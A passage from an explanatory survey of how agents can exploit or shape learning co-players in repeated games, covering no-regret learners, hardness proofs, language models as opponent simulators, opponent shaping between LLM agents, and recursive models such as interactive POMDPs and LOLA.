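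The learner's next move is predictable except at ties. If it always plays heads at a tie and the focal agent knows this, the focal agent can win every round by alternating between heads and tails. The learner would have broken even by playing either side throughout, so its regret is T. If the learner flips a coin at ties, the focal agent breaks even on average in the tied rounds and wins all the others, for an average of 0.5 per round. The focal agent can't profit by avoiding ties, because it can only move the count further from a tie by playing the side that loses.

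The same alternation works less well against multiplicative weights. After a tied round, the learner's totals are 1 and −1, and it plays the action with the higher total with probability e^η / (e^η + e^−η). The focal agent's expected reward is tanh(η) in the next round and 0 in the tied rounds, so it averages tanh(η)/2 per round. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) derive this average in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*.

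| Learner | Probability of the predictable side after a tied round | Focal agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, coin flip at ties | 1 | 0.5 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.050 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

A slow learner barely reacts to a single round, so the focal agent gains little from knowing how it will react. Over 10,000 rounds, the focal agent earns about 5,000 from the fictitious player and about 50 from the slowest learner in the table. A cleverer plan can't earn much more, because the bounds that Assos and colleagues prove limit any policy in this game to η/2 per round.

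### Zero-sum games

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value v, the highest average reward the focal agent can guarantee itself against any opponent. A no-regret learner limits the focal agent's total reward over T rounds to vT plus the learner's regret. This is because some fixed reply to the focal agent's average behaviour would have held the focal agent to v per round or less, and the learner does worse than that reply by at most its regret.

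Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, use this limit to show that a simple policy is nearly optimal. In each round, the focal agent computes the learner's current probabilities and plays the action with the highest immediate expected reward. That action always earns at least v, so the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible total by no more than the learner's regret. Action prediction, which led to permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is therefore almost enough in a zero-sum game.

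Assos and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a learner that adjusts its probabilities continuously instead of once per round. Against this learner, the focal agent's total payoff depends only on how often it plays each action, not on the order, so one fixed randomised strategy is optimal. The focal agent can find this strategy efficiently by minimising a convex function, since any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum. The strategy earns at most ln(m)/η more than vT, where m is the number of actions available to the learner.

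The surplus comes from the early rounds, when the learner is still trying bad actions. Suppose that in matching pennies the learner has a third action that always gives the focal agent 1. The learner plays this action a third of the time at first and gradually abandons it. A focal agent that plays heads and tails equally often gains about ln(3/2)/η in the meantime, or about 41 when η = 0.01.

When the learner updates once per round, the same fixed strategy earns at least as much as in continuous time. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best policy can add at most ηT/2 to the continuous-time optimum by exploiting the learner's delayed reactions, as in matching pennies. Slower learning increases what the learner loses while abandoning bad actions but reduces what it loses by being predictable. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, the sum of the two bounds is smallest at η ≈ 0.015, where it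 limits the focal agent's surplus to about 148, or 0.015 per round.

### The value of committing first

Other games have no single value to serve as a baseline, so the usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value. This is the most the focal agent can get in one round if it announces its strategy, which may be random, and the co-player then chooses its best reply, with ties resolved in the focal agent's favour. It is never lower than the focal agent's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the running example it is 1, because the co-player's best reply to any announced strategy is to defect.

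Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that the focal agent can earn an average arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under mild assumptions about the game. The agent plays the Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended reply is strictly the best one. The learner can then deviate in only a vanishing share of rounds, since each deviation adds to its regret. Linear programming finds this strategy in polynomial time. But the guarantee doesn't extend to several co-players. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the focal agent earns less than the Stackelberg value.

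Whether the focal agent can earn more depends on the game and on the learner. Deng and colleagues show that it can't, in the long run, if the rewards always add up to a constant or if the learner has only two actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the second condition. Defection always earns the learner at least 1 more than cooperation, so each act of cooperation adds at least 1 to its regret, and a no-regret learner almost always defects in the end. The learners in the shaping experiments could be led to cooperate because their updates accounted for the focal agent's response to cooperation. Regret doesn't include that response, because it is calculated with the focal agent's past moves held fixed.

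With three actions, the focal agent can sometimes beat the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose cumulative reward is far below another's. Multiplicative weights is one such learner. In the following version of their example, the focal agent's reward is listed first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
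|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agent plays Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Focal agent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the focal agent commits to Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner replies with Middle and the focal agent loses 2. If the probability is 1/2 or less, no reply gives the focal agent more than 0. But suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, the learner plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the focal agent plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

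| Rounds completed | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of Top | 10 | −500 | 0 |
| 500 of Top, 10 of Bottom | 0 | −490 | 0 |
| 500 of Top, 500 of Bottom | −490 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until round 510 and Right from then on. Middle would be the best reply to Bottom, but its total payoff is so low after the first half that it catches up only at the end of the game. The focal agent earns 2 in each of the last 490 rounds, or about 980 in all. Deng and colleagues prove that this plan earns almost 1 per round against any mean-based learner in a long enough game, if the small payoff (0.02 here) is chosen to suit the learner.

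The learner ends with no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Yet it would have gained 490 if it had played Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret counts missed gains of this kind. If a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, an optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against it in any game. According to Assos and colleagues, Mansour and others showed in 2022 that no other learners have this protection.

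### Why the best plan is hard to compute

Deng and colleagues describe the search for the best plan as a control problem. The state is the learner's totals, which shift with each of the focal agent's moves, and the highest total determines what the learner will do. They left open how to solve it. Later work shows that no efficient method solves the problem in every game unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Few computer scientists expect that to be true.

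The first such proof, by Assos and colleagues (2024), concerns fictitious play with a fixed rule for breaking ties. It uses the Hamiltonian Cycle problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of points connected by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Assos and colleagues turn any such set of points and roads into a game in which the focal agent's actions are the roads and the learner has two actions for each point, a normal one and an alarm.

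1. Taking a road adds 1 to the total of the point it leads to and lowers that of the point it leaves. As long as the focal agent follows a path, the learner plays the point that the path has just reached.
2. The focal agent earns 1 if it takes a road out of the point the learner is playing, and 0 otherwise.
3. Leaving a point adds 0.85 to its alarm. If the path leaves the same point twice, the alarm reaches 1.7, the learner switches to it, and the focal agent earns nothing in that round.

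With n points and n + 1 rounds, the focal agent can earn 1 in every round only if the round trip exists. An efficient algorithm for the best policy would therefore solve Hamiltonian Cycle, which is NP-complete. But the proof only shows that it is hard to tell a total payoff of T from one of T − 1, a difference that would hardly matter in practice. The proof also concerns fictitious play, which is not a no-regret learner.

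In March 2025 a second proof removed both limitations. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within cT of the best possible against multiplicative weights, for some constant c > 0. The worst-case shortfall of any such algorithm therefore grows in proportion to the length of the game. The result holds even for very slow learners, such as one with η = 1/T^0.99, and for games whose number of actions is a small power of T.

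The proof starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every road has weight 1 or 2 and the aim is to find the heaviest tour. A slow learner doesn't respond to a single move, so the focal agent has to play each road about k times in a row. It earns a road's weight by playing the next road of the tour while the learner is still playing that one. Alarms stop it from using any point much more than k times. The best total is then about k times the weight of the heaviest tour, and a nearly optimal policy would reveal a nearly heaviest tour. Finding a tour within about a thousandth of the maximum is NP-hard, so the proof establishes a loss of only about a thousandth of the best total.

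Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result from multiplicative weights to every mean-based learner whose probabilities are a fixed function of the history, provided that the gap at which it drops an action grows sufficiently more slowly than T. They also let the focal agent randomise in every round, but compare it only with the best plan that doesn't randomise. The unavoidable loss is again cT, even though randomising makes the Stackelberg strategy easy to compute.

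The reduction uses the independent set problem, which asks for the largest group of points in a network with no two directly connected. In the game, the focal agent activates a point by repeatedly playing an action that raises the total of a matching learner action. Once that learner action has the highest total, the focal agent can "harvest" the point. Each round of harvesting earns 1 if the learner plays the matching action, and lowers that action's total by 1. Every connection has an alarm that counts activations at both ends, so activating two connected points gives the alarm the highest total and stops the reward. The focal agent can therefore earn a high reward only by activating a large independent set. If it randomises, it can activate many points a little at a time, but such a set can still be recovered from the counts of its actions.

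The constant c is at most 1/48 in this proof, with the focal agent's rewards between 0 and 1, but the loss is large relative to what is attainable. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis start from networks in which it is NP-hard to tell whether the largest independent set has a given size or is at most 1/128 as large. Their construction loses a factor of at most 36 in converting sets to rewards and back, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 36/128, or about 28 per cent, of the best total in every one of these games.

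### What worst-case hardness leaves open

In all three proofs the focal agent can predict the learner perfectly. Optimising is still hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the games constructed for the proofs offer no shortcut for searching them. The proofs don't show that small games are hard. The totals of a fictitious player or a multiplicative-weights learner depend only on how often the focal agent has played each of its actions, so the focal agent can solve the game exactly by working backwards over these counts. In the game with Top and Bottom, 1,000 rounds give about half a million possible combinations of counts, which a computer can handle easily. With three actions there are about 168 million, and with ten about 3 × 10²³.

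The problem can also be tractable when the game or the learner has special structure. Assos and colleagues list efficient solutions for games with two actions per player against multiplicative weights, for learners with a small bounded memory, and for certain auctions and contracts. In one of the auction results, Braverman and others show that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract nearly all of the value the trade creates. Against a learner with no swap regret, the fixed Stackelberg strategy is already nearly optimal, so the focal agent needs no elaborate plan.

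No efficient algorithm does well in every game, but a heuristic may still do well in ordinary ones. The hard games depend on exact payoffs and on a number of actions that grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much the payoffs could vary randomly before the problem stopped being hard. They also leave open whether it is hard to optimise against a learner that takes successive gradient steps from its current strategy, as the naive learners in the shaping experiments do.

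## Sequence models and language models as simulators

In the hardness proofs, the focal agent knows its co-player's exact learning rule. Usually it has only records of play, but it can build a simulator from them by training a neural network to predict the next item in a record.

The focal agent's record lists its observations, rewards and actions in order. In a repeated game, the observation after each round consists of both agents' actions, so a network that predicts the next observation also predicts the co-player's move. To simulate a course of play, the focal agent appends a candidate action to the record and samples the next observation and reward from the network's predictions. It then samples its own next action from the same network and repeats the process for as many rounds as it needs.

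### Inferring a strategy from the history

The network's weights stay fixed during play, but its predictions depend on the whole history in its input, so they can improve from round to round. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training on records from many different co-players encourages it, because a network that identifies its co-player's strategy from the early rounds will predict the later rounds better.

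Weis and colleagues pretrained their network on 200,000 games between random strategies with one round of memory. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For such co-players, the best possible prediction has a simple form. If the co-player has cooperated in k of the n rounds that followed a given outcome, it will cooperate after the next such outcome with probability

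(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the counting model with a separate set of counters for each outcome, all starting at 1. If a co-player has cooperated 7 times out of 8 after mutual cooperation, the model gives a probability of 0.8 that it will do so again. The network has to learn to approximate this rule from examples. For an outcome that hasn't occurred yet, even a perfectly trained network can only give the starting value of 0.5.

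### Predictive Policy Improvement

Weis and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), uses the network both as a simulator and as a starting point for the agent's policy. After a history x, the agent takes action a with probability

π(a | x) = p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a)) / Z.

Here p(a | x) is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, Q(x, a) is the average reward in rollouts that begin with a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rollouts extend 15 rounds ahead, and β is 0.01.

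With such a small β, each improvement changes the policy only slightly. Suppose the network gives both actions a probability of 0.5, and the rollouts give 15 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The formula multiplies the odds of cooperation by exp(0.01 × 13), or about 1.14, which raises its probability to 0.53. The steps are small because the rollouts assume that the agent will keep playing as the network predicts, so a large change of policy would make the estimated values wrong.

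The improvements accumulate through retraining. In each of 30 phases, the agent plays 20,000 games with the improved policy, adds them to all the earlier data, and retrains the network from random initial weights. If the value gap stayed at 13 and the network reproduced each new policy exactly, 30 phases would raise the probability of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.98. Keeping the older games in the data slows this increase.

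Each retraining changes the policy, which changes the data for the next retraining. Weis and colleagues call a stable point of this loop a predictive equilibrium, meaning that no agent's network could better predict the play that all the networks together produce. They prove that under standard continuity conditions there is a local version, in which no small adjustment of the weights improves the predictions. The definition covers only play that occurs, so the networks can be wrong about what would follow an action that no agent takes any more.

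### Cooperation in a mixed population

The experiments used a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives 0. If only one agent defects, it gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy of the kind used in pretraining. The agent received no information about which kind it faced. Weis and colleagues compared PPI with A2C, a standard model-free algorithm, which trained the same kind of recurrent network without a simulator.

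Across ten training runs, both PPI and A2C agents learned to cooperate with other learners. Partway through training, they began each game by trying to extort the co-player, and cooperation then rose as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents collapsed into mutual defection. The same happened when each agent was given its co-player's identity at the start of the game, either as the probabilities that define a fixed strategy or as a flag for another learner. An agent that knows who its co-player is doesn't need to infer this from the history. It can also keep a separate policy for other learners, so learning to adapt to fixed strategies need not make it open to influence by a learner.

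Experiments also tested the three-step account of how extortion turns into cooperation. Weis and colleagues first trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response to each within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which still adapted within each game and so could be led into cooperating on unfair terms. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 per round, more than the frozen agent but less than it would have earned from full cooperation.

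When the same experiment was run with A2C, the exploiting agent averaged about 1.25. With these payoffs, the co-player could then average at most 0.5. Weis and colleagues could not tell whether A2C had found a better exploiter or the frozen A2C learner was easier to exploit.

When two PPI extortioners trained against each other, their mutual attempts at influence led both to cooperate. Pairs of A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but some fell back into mutual defection. Cooperation in the mixed population therefore does not require a simulator, though a simulator may make training steadier.

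Random sampling covers the fixed strategies well because each consists of only five numbers. There is no comparable way to sample the strategies of people, or of agents that communicate in language. A pretrained language model is a possible substitute, since its training text includes many examples of people bargaining, making promises and retaliating.

### Simulating a negotiating partner

The simplest way to use a language model as a simulator is to ask it for a prediction. In one prompt, *EpiAgent* (2026) gives the model the state of a game, the agent's chosen action and a written belief about the opponent, and asks for the opponent's most likely reply. Because the prompt includes the agent's action, the model predicts a reaction to it. But the model returns a single move, and computing expected utility requires probabilities or many sampled replies.

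In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model simulate whole negotiations. Two agents negotiate repeatedly, with up to ten turns each time. In one game, a seller has a production cost of 43, a buyer has a budget of 63, and neither knows the other's figure. The buyer earns the budget minus the price, the seller earns the price minus the cost, and both earn nothing without a deal. In the other game, each agent holds 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of another it values at 2.5 per unit. The other agent's holdings and values are the reverse, so each would gain 50 if they traded all 25 units of the resource they value less.

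At each turn, the focal agent goes through four steps:

1. It devises five strategies and writes a message for each.
2. A second language model reads the record of all past negotiations, summarises how the counterpart behaves and takes over its role.
3. The focal agent's own model and this simulator play out the rest of the negotiation after each message.
4. The focal agent sends the message with the highest simulated reward.

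The simulator imitates the counterpart's average past behaviour, as in fictitious play. It can therefore predict how the counterpart will react within a negotiation, but not how it will learn from one negotiation to the next.

The simulator is prompted to assume the best outcome for the focal agent when it is unsure how the counterpart would reply. This encourages the agent to try demanding offers, and the real replies are then added to the record and correct the simulator's predictions. A wrong guess usually does little more harm than one failed deal. In the running example, however, an agent whose record contains only cooperation would assume that defection goes unpunished, and if it defected against grim trigger, it would lose the counterpart's cooperation permanently.

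Liu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 against a counterpart based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that also remembered past negotiations. The table shows each model's change in reward in the buyer-seller game relative to the same model without help, averaged over ten runs. In the middle column of results, a language model picks one of several messages without simulating the negotiation.

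| Model and role | More time to reason | Choice without simulation | Choice by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | not available | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | not available | +10.6 | +14.7 |

The margins of error range from 0.9 to 3.1, so simulating negotiations was clearly better than choosing a message without simulation for the buyers based on Qwen3 and Llama, but not for the sellers based on Claude and Qwen3. For those sellers, most of the gain came from having several messages to choose from. Across both the negotiations and the resource game, the full method had the highest average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and role. Asking the model to imagine all the negotiations in a single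 long answer did worse than the full method in those 11.

Simulation takes a lot of computation. With Gemini as the focal agent, simulation with four candidate messages raised the reward by 12.1 but used 11 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the plain model. Using ten candidates raised the reward by 12.7, only 0.6 more than with four, and used 29 times as many tokens as the plain model.

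Liu and colleagues also bound the effect of simulator error. The error at a turn is the largest amount by which the simulator misjudges the probability of any set of replies. For rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's estimated value is off by at most the sum of these errors over the counterpart's remaining turns. Five turns with an error of 0.05 each can distort the value by up to 0.25. For the bound to hold, the simulator has to be this accurate after every possible history, including those with offers the focal agent has never made.

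These negotiations have two parties, fixed roles and, in the buyer-seller game, a single price to settle. The counterparts were also language models, which may be easier than people for another language model to imitate.

### Shaping between language models

The counterparts in the negotiation study adapted by reading their history, whereas the language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) change their weights as they play. The paper's method, ShapeLLM, adapts Shaper to models without recurrent memory by writing the memory into the prompt. The shaping agent's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome.

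All agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each chose an action by producing a single token and learned by PPO. Games lasted 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every game, while the shaping agent updated only after a series of five games, to increase its total reward over the series. The shaping agent learned from its effect on the real co-player, without a simulator.

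After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average reward per round, with the shaping agent's first in the last column.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaping agent with naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaping agent | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

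The bonus made mutual cooperation the shaping agent's best outcome, and it led the naive learner to cooperate too. In the Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of the naive pairs settled for hunting hare alone, whereas every run with a shaping agent reached the better outcome. Giving a naive learner the same running counts did not produce shaping.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the co-player scored 0.10, although it could have secured 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies it lost almost every round, when flipping a coin would have let it break even. The scores were this lopsided partly because the naive learner was weak. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that they tested only one small model, and only games with two actions and no conversation. Agents that can promise or threaten in words might be easier or harder to shape.

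### How accurately language models predict others

A high reward doesn't show that an agent predicts its co-player well. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured reward and prediction accuracy separately in a hide-and-seek game with the payoffs of matching pennies. The opponents were algorithms that learn about the player they face, and the more advanced ones also model that player's learning. Since the experimenters knew the exact probability of each opponent's every move, they could score a forecast against that probability as well as the move that followed.

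Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves raised its score as seeker against the most advanced of these opponents from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match, but its predictions remained poor. On a small set of recorded games, the mean squared error was 0.131 after this kind of training, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50 per cent.

Xie and colleagues then trained the model directly on the opponents' true probabilities. When it was told the opponent's type and settings, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the 0.059 for always answering 50 per cent. On a new set of games, withholding that information raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained the model further, leaving the information out of half the examples. Its error without the information fell to 0.034, but its forecasts of the simplest learning opponent got worse.

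GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had similar trouble. When it was not given the opponent's type or rules, its mean squared error was 0.064, or a typical error of about 25 percentage points. Asking it to state the opponent's belief as well did not clearly improve its predictions. A predictor trained on the task did better from the same histories, so they contained information that GPT-5.4 did not use.

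When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's rules, it calculated the probability almost exactly in 52 of 54 cases. In another test, giving it the opponent's current belief raised the share of best moves from 67 to 96 per cent. The model's main difficulty was therefore inferring the opponent's state from the history, which is the task a simulator is meant to do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also from 2026, looks for such beliefs in the internal activity of Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss 20B. According to its title, the trouble comes from broken links between observations, beliefs and actions.

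*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of language models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to give answers people approve of. The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and its advantage persisted when both models received the same prompt.

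The further-trained models predicted people better in games played only once, in choices between lotteries and in the first round of repeated games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the extra training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave, so the predictions miss the reciprocity and retaliation that develop over repeated rounds. A focal agent that simulates a person with an ordinary chat model may therefore underestimate how that person will react to being exploited. The win counts show only which model in a pair predicts better, and even the better one may be too inaccurate to plan with.

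In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found a related mismatch in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions declined over the rounds, but language models' contributions stayed level or rose, regardless of model size. A focal agent that used such a model to predict people would expect too much cooperation in later rounds.

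None of these studies tested the newest models of autumn 2026, so the error rates they report may already be out of date. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most earlier work had language models play each other and that few studies used records of human play, a gap in the evidence that newer models do not close by themselves.

### Reading the co-player's program

A focal agent that can read its co-player's policy doesn't need to infer it from history. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents policies as ordinary source code. A language model reads the co-player's program, writes one in response, and revises it using the results of simulated games and tests that check whether the code runs. Lin and colleagues report that this method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task in a grid world.

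Source code also shows off-path behaviour, meaning what the co-player would do in situations that don't arise during play, such as grim trigger's instruction to defect forever once the other player defects. But the method works only if the policy is short enough to read and the co-player discloses the program it actually runs. In the tested tasks, both agents gain from being understood, so neither has a reason to hide its program. If the co-player's program also reads the focal agent's, its behaviour depends on the response the focal agent is trying to choose.

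## Agents that predict each other

If the focal agent and its co-player each choose a move by running the other's program, neither program ever returns an answer, because each run starts a new run of the other program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe this failure in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They add that a general procedure for predicting programs would allow a version of the liar's paradox, in which a program predicts its own output and then returns the opposite.

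Agents that learn about each other from play face the same regress. To predict its co-player, the focal agent must predict what the co-player expects it to do, which depends on what the co-player thinks the focal agent expects, and so on. In matching pennies, where the focal agent wins if the coins match, this reasoning cycles between heads and tails.

| Step of reasoning | Move |
|---|---|
| The co-player plays heads out of habit | Heads |
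| The focal agent expects this and matches it | Heads |
| The co-player expects that and avoids it | Tails |
| The focal agent expects that and matches it | Tails |
| The co-player expects that and avoids it | Heads |

### Stopping at a finite depth

One solution is to cut off the regress, as *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) does with interactive POMDPs. In an ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent cannot see the state of the environment, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. In an interactive POMDP, the agent assigns probabilities to pairs (s, m), where s is a physical state and m is a model of the co-player.

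Some models are simple rules, such as random choice, fictitious play or a finite automaton. In others, the co-player has beliefs, rewards and abilities, and acts optimally given these. Its beliefs may include models of the focal agent, which makes the models nested. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can observe or change another's model directly, so the focal agent can influence the co-player's beliefs only through what the co-player observes.

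Let β be the focal agent's belief. After its own action a and observation o, the new belief is

β′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ β(s, m) · Pr(b | m) · P(s′ | s, a, b) · Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(m′ | m, a, b, s′),

where the sum runs over s, m and the co-player's action b. To find Pr(b | m), the focal agent solves the co-player's decision problem as m describes it. The last factor is the probability that the co-player observes something that turns m into m′, so the focal agent has to carry out the co-player's belief update inside its own.

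Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents and a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door has a payoff of -100, opening the other door 10, and listening -1. A listener hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Suppose that both agents initially think the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the focal agent knows this. Both listen, and the focal agent hears a growl on the left. It now believes the following:

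| | Co-player gives "left" a probability of 0.85 | Co-player gives "left" a probability of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

The focal agent is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5 per cent sure that the co-player also thinks so. It needs the second number because the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one, after which earlier growls no longer indicate where the tiger is.

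The recursion ends at level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the actions of others as noise, in this case a 10 per cent chance per round that each door opens. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models, a level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on. With three rounds to play, a level-0 agent that thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door listens twice, then opens a door if both growls came from the same side. A level-1 agent can calculate that its level-0 co-player will open a door in the third round with probability 0.745, whereas an agent that treats its co-player as constant noise cannot predict when a door is likely to open.

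If the agent considers M models at each level, solving the problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about a thousand POMDPs at level 3. Solving a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable.

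An agent that models others this way can compute a best response without assuming that they are in equilibrium, and it never has to choose between several equilibria. But as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge, it may fail to predict a co-player that reasons more deeply than it does. In the matching pennies table, an agent that reasons one level below its co-player loses every round. The level-0 assumption also affects every level above it, since starting the table with tails would reverse all the moves.

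### When both agents use LOLA

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly predicts that the other will learn naively. Meulemans and colleagues see this as a common flaw in learning-aware methods, which often implicitly assume that the co-player is not learning-aware.

A small game shows the size of the error. Player 1 controls x and receives xy, while player 2 controls y and receives −xy. A naive learner with step size η would change x by ηy, or y by −ηx. If each player instead anticipates a naive step by the other and differentiates exactly, the steps are

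η(y − 2ηx) for x, and −η(x + 2ηy) for y.

At x = y = 1 and η = 0.5, player 1 expects y to fall by 0.5, but y falls by 1. Player 2 expects x to rise by 0.5, but x does not change.

Two update rules are consistent if each is the right response to the other. In this game, the consistent steps are the LOLA steps divided by 1 + 2η². With these steps, y falls by 0.667 from the same point, exactly as player 1 expects. Adding levels of prediction converges to these steps only if η is below about 0.71. At η = 1, the predicted steps grow without limit as levels are added, although a consistent pair still exists.

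COLA ("consistent LOLA"), proposed by Willi, Letcher and others in 2022, searches for such a pair directly. It trains one neural network per agent to output that agent's learning step, and penalises any gap between that step and the one the agent would take if it used the other network's output to predict the other agent's step. This makes the two networks consistent with each other, but a COLA agent still mispredicts a co-player that learns in some other way, such as a naive learner.

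### A prior that contains the truth

A Bayesian agent can spread its prior over many co-player policies and update on the observed play, instead of fixing the depth of its co-player's reasoning in advance. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this works for two or more agents at once. The agents play an infinitely repeated game, observe all actions, know their own payoffs and always play a best response to their beliefs. The essential condition is a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior gives positive probability to the policies the others use. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that the agents eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium, or come as close to one as desired.

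The argument has three steps.

1. If the prior gives the true policy a weight of 0.001, it gives every course of play at least 0.001 times its true probability. Suppose the co-player is deterministic. The probabilities that the focal agent gave to the co-player's actual moves, multiplied together, can then never fall below 0.001. Ten predictions of 0.5 or less would push the product under that limit, so this can happen in at most nine rounds. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins from 1962 extends the result to random policies and to predictions about the whole future.
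2. Each agent plays a best response to its beliefs, and after enough rounds these beliefs are nearly right about everything that happens. They may still be wrong about off-path behaviour.
3. Some Nash equilibrium produces nearly the same play. With two agents, we can construct it by giving each agent the off-path behaviour that the other expects of it. This makes the expectations correct without changing what happens.

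The running example shows why the third step matters. Suppose both agents always cooperate because each falsely believes that the other plays grim trigger. Their policies are not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could defect forever and earn 50 instead of 30. But two grim-trigger policies are a Nash equilibrium, and they produce the same cooperation in every round.

The equilibrium in the theorem can be a bad one. For example, two agents that each begin by expecting the other to always defect will both defect forever, making their predictions correct.

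### Why a grain of truth is hard to supply

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies that satisfies the condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a set round or until the co-player defects, then defects forever. Grim trigger is the version with no set round. A best response to any mixture of these policies has the same form. For instance, if the co-player will start defecting in round 10, the best response is to start in round 9. Two Bayesian agents with priors over this class therefore end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever.

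The property disappears when we add tit-for-tat. After a defection, cooperating again is worth 27 against tit-for-tat and 9 against any policy that never forgives, while defecting forever is worth 10 against either. Returning to cooperation is therefore better if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1/18, but no policy in the enlarged class does this. Adding the missing policy changes the agents' beliefs and therefore the best response, which may again lie outside the class. Meulemans and colleagues call this circular dependency, in which the class has to contain the best responses to priors over itself, the core of the grain-of-truth problem.

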